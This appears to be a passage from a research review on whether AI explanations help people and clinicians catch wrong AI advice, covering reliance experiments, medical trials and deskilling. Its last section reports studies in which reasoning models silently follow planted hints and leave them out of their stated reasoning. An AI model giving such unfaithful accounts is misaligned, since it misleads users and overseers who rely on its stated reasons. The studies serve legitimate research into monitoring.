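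| | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The small differences in the first two columns could be chance, but the difference in the last column is too large for that. People with an explanation read less of the evidence and decided about equally well, so the explanation may have saved them time. The risk is that fewer people would notice if the summary left out what the documents showed.

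Nearly all participants opened at least some evidence. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, only 10–28% of people clicked links to evidence on other websites. Easier access probably explains part of the difference. But the participants were also paid and had up to five minutes for each claim, and someone using a chatbot on the bus is likely to read less.

### Measuring whether people catch more mistakes

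An experiment that only reports how often people agreed with the AI can't show whether an explanation helped, because agreeing is a mistake when the advice is wrong. Agreement with correct advice and agreement with wrong advice need to be measured separately.

Let a be the model's accuracy. Let Rc be the share of final decisions that are correct when the advice is right, and Rw the share that are correct when the advice is wrong. Then

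team accuracy = a × Rc + (1 − a) × Rw

Suppose a model gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 80 of them.

| | Rc | Rw | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 85% | 50% | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78% |
| With explanations | 90% | 30% | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78% |

The explanations made people accept more advice, both right and wrong. People gained four correct decisions and lost four, so the total did not change. Right advice was four times as common as wrong advice, so a five-point rise in Rc offset a 20-point fall in Rw.

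The total also doesn't reflect how serious each case is. If the four new mistakes were missed drug interactions and the four new successes spared people a needless phone call, the explanations did harm.

Someone who always follows the model has an Rc of 100%, an Rw of 0% and a team accuracy of a. As with the doctor's overrides, a person does better than that only if more than half of their rejections are right. Here, people without explanations rejected right advice 12 times and wrong advice 10 times, so they would have done better by always following the model, which would have scored 80%.

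### Explanations that make people agree

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Participants got advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical details and was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and of the details, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

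| What participants saw | Rc | Rw | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments, all explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Across the whole experiment, people made correct decisions about three percentage points more often with explanations (about 16% higher odds). The gain came from accepting right advice more often (75% with explanations, 70% without). People rejected wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, a difference that could be chance. There was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

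All four groups would have done better by always following the AI, which would have given them 75% accuracy. Participants rejected right advice about twice as often as wrong advice. In a setting like this, an explanation that only makes people more likely to accept advice improves their accuracy, but so would telling them to accept every recommendation.

The separate assessments had a similar effect. Participants became more willing to accept the advice when they could see that the assessments of the photographs and the details agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. In many real systems, agreement would make the advice more likely to be right, and it would be reasonable to rely on it.

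The experiment was too small to show whether explanations slightly change how often people catch the AI's errors. It could reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 points or more in overall accuracy, and the AI was wrong about just four of each person's 16 cars.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. They saw a language model's prediction alone or with an explanation written to be neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

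Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the AI most often with the neutral explanation and somewhat less often with the extremely persuasive one, so an explanation doesn't need persuasive wording to increase agreement. An unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

Probably no explanation could have helped with these predictions. A participant who reads that a student has missed few classes still can't verify that the student will pass, so under Fok and Weld's rule we would expect no gain.

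### What the averages show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People with explained AI advice did better on average than people with no AI. They did only slightly better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations, a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still.

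Haag compared lists of influential factors, similar past examples, and statements of what would have changed the result, and found no significant difference between these types of explanation. The types differ in form, and an explanation in any of these forms can be useful or useless, so the finding doesn't count against the view that verification matters. The analysis covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so it offers little guidance on the open task in case D.

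An average can also hide large differences between tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task, and recommends judging it by people's decisions and recovery from errors as well as their confidence and trust. If a company's survey finds that staff like the explanations, it still doesn't show whether they catch more mistakes.

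### Keeping the two judgements separate

Explanations are meant to help people judge advice better. Another approach is to withhold the advice until people have made up their own minds. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer is the decision, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

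Berger and colleagues tested this procedure on data from existing experiments rather than live. They combined the answers that people had given without AI, using every possible pair of people. The ten datasets covered tasks such as spotting faked videos and false headlines, and some came from doctors. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

Four of the experiments had also tested explained advice, in 16 conditions with 1,423 people. The independent method was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. All three where it was worse came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51.1% of the time on that task, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

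The method improves accuracy for a surprising reason. It catches less wrong advice than people do when they see the AI's recommendation.

| When a person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final decision followed the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final decision rejected the AI | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right, but the tie-breaker had no first answer to keep. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, accepting more of its right answers improved accuracy more than rejecting its wrong ones.

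This makes the method attractive when all mistakes are about equally harmful. It is less attractive when following wrong advice is far worse than ignoring right advice, since overall accuracy could rise while the most harmful mistakes became more common. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In a real office, that person would know that the first had disagreed with the AI, which might affect their answer.

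### How expertise changes the effect

Whether a check succeeds depends partly on what the person already knows, as the pharmacist and the patient in the verapamil example show. The evidence is mixed, however, on whether explanations help experts most.

For *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019), Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues had 529 people play a game in which three diners split the bill and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. An adviser recommended a dish in each round, with or without an explanation. Explanations swayed only the players who reported very little familiarity with this kind of game. Among those who reported more, explanations led to automation bias.

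Players who said they were familiar with the game reported more trust in the adviser but followed its advice less. People's stated trust is therefore a poor predictor of what they will do.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who use AI at work. Six were doctors, and their accounts suggest that the same explanation can slow down an expert and give a trainee too little help. Experts wanted short signals that would support or challenge a judgement they had already formed, while trainees wanted fuller reasons they could learn from. One radiologist complained that the systems showed everyone the same thing. These are a few people's opinions, not a measured effect on decisions, but they fit the idea that an explanation is less useful when reading it takes longer than checking the claim, as it may for an expert.

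The bankers in the same study had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. Some saw refusals that seemed to overlook important facts, such as a past bankruptcy having followed a natural disaster, but the system gave them little means of correcting them. Checking a decision doesn't help the customer if the person checking can't change it.

The effort of weighing advice also adds up. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that sometimes withheld its advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the second AI's advice, while others tended to accept less of it. When the AI advised on every decision, the self-described experts accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on, although all of it was appropriate.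 Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the burden of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own view.

That experiment did not test explanations, but it suggests a drawback to attaching a long one to every recommendation. When p is tiny and L is small, reading the explanation takes more time than it saves. A developer could show one line of the explanation by default and let people open the rest.

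### Lay people who ask chatbots about their health

The patient in case C has no professional training and perhaps nobody to ask. The largest relevant experiment is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Participants were asked to name possible causes of the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots. The others used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

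| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full description, with no user | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with chatbots chose the right action about as often as people without them, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The group without chatbots had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one.

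Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information. In another case, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Users often left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. The chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, far more often than users named one at the end. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were right, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. Users shortened the list but were hardly better than chance at choosing which suggestions to keep, so their d in the formula was close to zero.

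The chatbots in this study are now old, and current ones know more medicine and may ask better questions. But medical knowledge was not the main obstacle, since the models already did very well when given the full description. Bean and colleagues also found that exam-style tests and simulated patients did not predict how real users would fare, so a developer has to test a new chatbot with lay people to learn whether they can use it safely.

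Another study, *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 participants directly whether a chatbot's advice about problems such as chest pain, rashes and headaches was accurate. Between 62% and 87% agreed that the accurate answers were accurate. The inaccurate answers were harder to judge. For one on chest pain, 42% said the advice was wrong, 27% thought it was accurate and 31% were neutral. For one on a rash, 58% said it was wrong.

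These people knew they were supposed to judge accuracy. Someone at home who wants reassurance is probably less suspicious. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A longer explanation is unlikely to help the patient taking verapamil catch wrong advice, but a chatbot can make it easier to phone a pharmacist by giving them the exact question to ask, such as whether the ritonavir in Paxlovid is safe with verapamil. The call takes five minutes, and the patient doesn't need to understand the reasoning behind the chatbot's answer.

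## What studies of clinicians using decision support found

Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Clinicians know more about what a wrong answer looks like, so an explanation might help them more.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. After two cases without AI, they saw a model's predictions for six more, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians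 also saw a heat map of the X-ray as an explanation.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The model's heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinicians in the study were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

| | Change without a heat map | Change with a heat map |
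|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect.

In the maze experiments, anyone could see that a path went through a wall. Here, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, guess that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and then discount the prediction.

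The figures also give a rough idea of how often the model can be biased before clinicians would do better without it. If it is biased for a share q of patients, its benefit and harm cancel out for clinicians without heat maps when 2.9 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q, which gives a q of about 20%.

Studies of decision support often mix three questions, each of which needs a different comparison:

- **Does AI help?** Researchers have to compare clinicians who have the advice with clinicians who don't.
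- **Does an explanation add anything?** They have to compare the same advice with and without an explanation.
- **Does an explanation help when the AI is wrong?** They have to make that comparison on the cases where the advice is wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues made all three comparisons, but many later researchers made only the first.

### Advice about images

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its 24 ratings were wrong. The AI gave no reasons. Its ratings varied in how confident they looked, but the researchers had set the confidence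 at random, so it didn't indicate which ratings were right.

The dermatologists were right 63% of the time on their own and 65% with the AI. Their accuracy rose by three points when the AI was right and fell by seven when it was wrong. The AI was right much more often than wrong, so they still gained overall, but only by about one point before rounding. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 79% of the time.

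In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish medical students and primary-care physicians looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and decided whether each ear was normal, was acutely infected, or had fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs again with probability scores that seemed to come from an AI. The researchers had made up the scores, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

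Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% overall. It rose from 67% to 83% on the photographs where the fictitious AI was right, but fell from 41% to 25% on those where it was wrong.

Both research teams recorded what participants thought before they saw the advice, so we can work out how often the advice changed their minds.

| | Dermatologists | Students and physicians judging eardrums |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right: final answer right | 10% (139 of 1,384) | 51% (784 of 1,530) |
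| Person right, AI wrong: final answer wrong | 14% (82 of 569) | 54% (174 of 322) |

The dermatologists mostly ignored the AI, while the people judging eardrums were far more willing to change their answers. When the AI contradicted a participant's answer, neither group followed it more often if it was right than if it was wrong. Some of the changes in the eardrum study probably had nothing to do with the AI, because even when it agreed with a participant's right answer, the participant switched to a wrong one 9% of the time.

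The AI therefore helped in both studies because it was right more often than the clinicians, not because they could tell when it was right. These results give little reason to rely on clinicians to catch the AI's errors.

AI has helped more clearly in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes two randomised trials with real patients. Both measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. With the software, that share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one of 1,058. A doctor can check a mark by looking at that spot, much as the radiologists could in the Swedish mammography trial.

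Marks help less when the software misses something. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten readers from England's breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large share of AI errors, but it suggests a risk that explanations may not address, because software that marks nothing usually gives no reason for a reader to check.

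### Open-ended diagnosis and treatment

A mark on an image shows a doctor where to look, while a diagnosis suggested by a language model may take the doctor nearly as much thought to check as to reach independently.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with their usual reference materials, either alone or with the language model GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The physicians may have gained little from GPT-4 because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

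A more recent experiment found a larger benefit. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Madrid hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions the doctor could ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after statistical adjustment these included the correct one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

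The comparison favored AI more than the one in the GPT-4 trial did, because doctors without the assistant could not look anything up. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors gained most on the hardest cases and did about eight points worse with the assistant on the easiest ones. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors did, so chance could produce part of this pattern.

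The most useful part of the study is how it measured agreement with wrong suggestions. The assistant ran even when doctors could not see it, and its main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations.

- When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%).
- When they could not see it, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%).

The doctors and the AI often made the same mistake independently, probably because the case misled both. The 57% figure alone would therefore have greatly overstated how often doctors copied the AI. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a plausible range of −3 to 37 points, so the study suggests overreliance but doesn't establish it.

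Evidence on treatment decisions is weaker. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 461 virtual urgent-care visits. Reviewers rated the AI's first recommendation optimal in 77% of visits and the physician's final one optimal in 67%. The AI was better at noticing danger signs and following guidelines, while physicians were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department. But the reviewers knew which recommendation came from the AI, and the researchers left out cases where the AI was unsure.

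### Whether an explanation adds anything

Only a few researchers have compared the same advice with and without an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance. With Jabbour and colleagues' accurate model, the heat map added a similarly small 1.5 points.

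Explanations can also have unwanted effects. Ba Srada and colleagues describe an experiment in which 121 clinicians screened patients for strep throat remotely. Those who saw an explained AI prediction judged the disease better than those who used a familiar checklist of symptoms, but they trusted the AI less and ordered more confirmatory tests for patients without the disease. The average testing rate was 0.30 with the checklist, 0.45 when the AI came with figures on its performance, and 0.51 when it came with a list of the factors behind its prediction.

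*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did not test AI advice without explanations, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI. The paper also acknowledges that clinicians saw only correct advice. Ordering extra tests was wasteful in this experiment, but it might have caught mistakes made by a less accurate AI.

General information about a tool may make little difference to how clinicians feel about it. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, gave 420 US family and internal medicine physicians an imaginary case with a recommendation from a program called MedAssist. They varied the decision, which was either to prescribe an antidepressant or to refer the patient for an attention deficit disorder assessment, and how much physicians read about the program.

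The extra information did not change the physicians' confidence in their decision or their view of whether MedAssist had improved care. The type of decision did not affect these main measures either, but physicians deciding on a prescription trusted MedAssist a little less and relied more on their own examination. In an earlier study by the same team, patients felt more comfortable after reading a slightly more detailed description of such a tool.

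These physicians rated their own reactions, and the case had no right answer to score them against. The information may have helped even though their confidence did not change, because a physician can make a better choice without feeling more confident. Only about 4% of the physicians the researchers contacted took part.

### Whether an explanation helps when the AI is wrong

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence for written reasons in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without AI, and the rest had advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms.

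| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with reasons as without them. GPT-4 was also right more often when it had to write out its reasons, so the radiologists who saw reasons received better advice.

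Among patients for whom all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, radiologists were right 94% of the time with reasons and 90% with a bare diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right, radiologists still did better with reasons, so the reasons may have helped somewhat. But radiologists given reasons accepted correct diagnoses 94% of the time even when the reasons contained errors, which suggests that many did not check the reasons closely.

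The list of five diagnoses had the worst result, perhaps because people who see several named options assume that the right one is among them. This result counts against the idea in the FDA's 2022 guidance that software should offer several options so that doctors keep thinking. But the comparison is rough because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different patients in each group.

Training alone does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average reasoning score was 84.9% with the ordinary advice and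 73.3% with the partly wrong advice. Physicians without the training might have done even worse.

A signal about which recommendations to doubt may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating from green to red, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

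This information gives no reasons for the diagnosis, but it makes checking easier by showing where to look first. The researchers tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so either could have produced the gain. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves.

Together, the experiments give a fairly clear answer on whether AI helps, at least with images. They suggest that heat maps add little to a correct prediction. Few experiments have directly tested whether a better kind of explanation helps clinicians reject wrong advice, so that is much less certain.

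Physicians can also rely too much on advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. An explanation that reminds doctors the advice comes from a computer is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent overreliance.

### Students, junior doctors and experienced doctors

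The eardrum study compared participants with different amounts of clinical experience. The table shows their accuracy on the three photographs that the fictitious AI got wrong.

| Clinical experience | Without AI | With wrong AI advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 points |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 points |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 points |

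The most experienced physicians remained the most accurate, but their accuracy fell by at least as many points as anyone else's. Using a different measure, Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced participants were misled more often. With only three photographs, neither pattern is well established.

Experience gave more protection in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

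Experienced clinicians can also rely too little on AI. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience relied less on the AI, including when it was right. Those with more than five years of experience gained about one point from it, about the same as their junior colleagues. A hospital therefore can't assume that senior doctors will use opaque advice better, although they may be more accurate to begin with.

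The studies do not show that junior and senior doctors need different explanations, although the nurses and doctors interviewed earlier suggested that they do. To test this, researchers would have to give junior and senior doctors the same wrong advice with several kinds of explanation.

### How far the experiments resemble practice

Nearly all these experiments used written cases or stored images. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, so wrong advice might do less harm. But a tired doctor with a full waiting room might check the advice less than a volunteer who knows that researchers are measuring accuracy.

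The AI was also wrong unusually often. The researchers made it wrong in 14% of the eardrum photographs, 21% of the skin lesions, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the two ChatGPT trials. They needed frequent errors to measure how clinicians respond to them, but the error rate affects the overall results. If the dermatologists had reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would have gained about 2.5 points (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 7) instead of one.

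Clinicians who see only one error in 200 cases may stop looking for errors, while those who see many may become suspicious of everything. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

The studies were also short, usually a single sitting, and nobody told the dermatologists which ratings were wrong until the end. A radiologist who uses the same product for two years may learn that it tends to mistake scars for tumours. That knowledge could help more than an on-screen explanation, but an hour-long experiment can't measure that benefit.

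Many of the models are also old. Much more accurate ones have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Better models should produce fewer wrong diagnoses, but nothing in the experiments suggests that clinicians would find the remaining errors easier to catch.

### Trials with real patients

Few researchers have followed clinicians and patients in ordinary practice. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review, found 11 studies of systems in use, only five of which measured results for patients.

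The largest test of a language model took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to comment on clinicians' notes in the electronic record.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is an early study, not a randomised trial. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice from the system in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians fully adopted that advice in 25 visits and partly adopted it in 42, so it influenced the notes in more than half of the 115 visits. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

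The physicians judged nearly all of the tool's suggestions to be in line with local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. In 118 visits, the advice reduced or removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a larger study of a later version of the tool in the same clinics, reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. All the clinicians surveyed thought it had improved their care. The benefit depended on fitting the tool into their normal work and actively encouraging them to use it.

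The randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured patient outcomes. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

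Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI. Treatment failure was rare in both groups, and many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so the study may not have been able to detect a benefit from better decisions. However, the experts worked from the notes, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care.

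The trial team also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as fully or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, clinicians probably ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

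Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a tool's errors. The Kenyan results suggest that when a tool is usually right and clinicians often ignore it, an explanation that quickly shows why an alert matters could do more good than one designed to expose errors. The Kenyan trial did not vary its explanations, so this is a guess.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who use AI for a long time may become worse at the task without it. The main evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Sánchez, of four colonoscopy centres in Poland. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

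The drop is large enough to matter, since missed adenomas can become cancers. But the study was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed. If the centres began to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, those examined without it would have had fewer to find. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

A loss of skill would weaken the case for explanations as a safeguard. The chance that a check catches a wrong answer, d in the formula for when checking is worthwhile, depends on what the checker can still do unaided. A doctor who no longer recognises a small adenoma will not notice that the software has missed one, however well the software explains the marks it does make. Sánchez suggests that hospitals regularly measure how well doctors perform without AI. A colonoscopy centre could do this by switching the software off for a random sample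 of examinations and comparing the detection rate with the rate before the software was introduced.

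## Advice that nobody present can check

A clinician who doubts a tool's advice can usually examine the patient again, and the patient in case C can phone a pharmacist, but the official in case D may have nobody to ask.

Suppose a city official asks a model how to reduce youth unemployment, and it proposes ten years of wage subsidies for firms that hire people under 25. The official trained as a lawyer. The task is open-ended and no city has run a programme like this before, so the model has no relevant track record. Its record on other plans would help only if people could agree on which of those plans were good.

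An economist could correct a wrong wage figure but couldn't easily confirm that the programme beats the alternatives. Experts may also share blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI for AI safety research, describes tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". Asking more experts would help if they made mistakes independently. Eleven economists who were each right 60% of the time would then have a correct majority about 75% of the time. If all eleven always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 60% of the time.

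The official can still ask the model for its reasons, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the plan, and a model can write convincing reasons for a bad plan.

### Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Researchers can't simply compare this text with everything that happens inside the model. Instead, they plant something that influences the answer and see whether the text mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this in four steps:

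1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answered A.
2. They asked the question again with a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. They kept only the questions on which the model switched to the cued answer.
4. A second model read the reasoning and judged whether it openly described the cue's influence.

DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for the company's ordinary model. It acknowledged subtler cues less often. In one test, a black square marked the right answer in a series of examples and then appeared beside an option in the real question. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged following the square 25% of the time. When the user only expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?", every model acknowledged the influence close to 0% of the time.

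Training may be partly responsible. Developers often train models on ratings of the whole response, and a tidy argument may get a better rating than one that defers to a professor. Chua and Evans had another model, GPT-4o, rate responses, and it gave higher ratings to those that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect, because they did not have access to the rating systems that developers use.

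More recent tests show large differences between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

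It also matters which text the official reads. Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Many products show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. Some prompts included a simple hint, with a wrong answer planted in the information around the question. Others included a complex hint, a rule that the model had to work through to find the planted answer.

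All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often did not mention them. GPT-5.5's rate of silently following the hint was 38 points higher than its rate of choosing the planted answer with no hint. For two other models, the difference was three points. Most models silently followed complex hints at close to the chance rate. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always disclosed it.

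One explanation is that the models can't do a long calculation without writing it down. They may also be less likely to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

If the model bases its plan on a long cost calculation, the calculation will probably appear in its reasoning. But if the official's request mentions that the mayor has promised to work with local employers, that remark could push the plan towards wage subsidies without appearing in the explanation.

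### Changing the question to test the explanation

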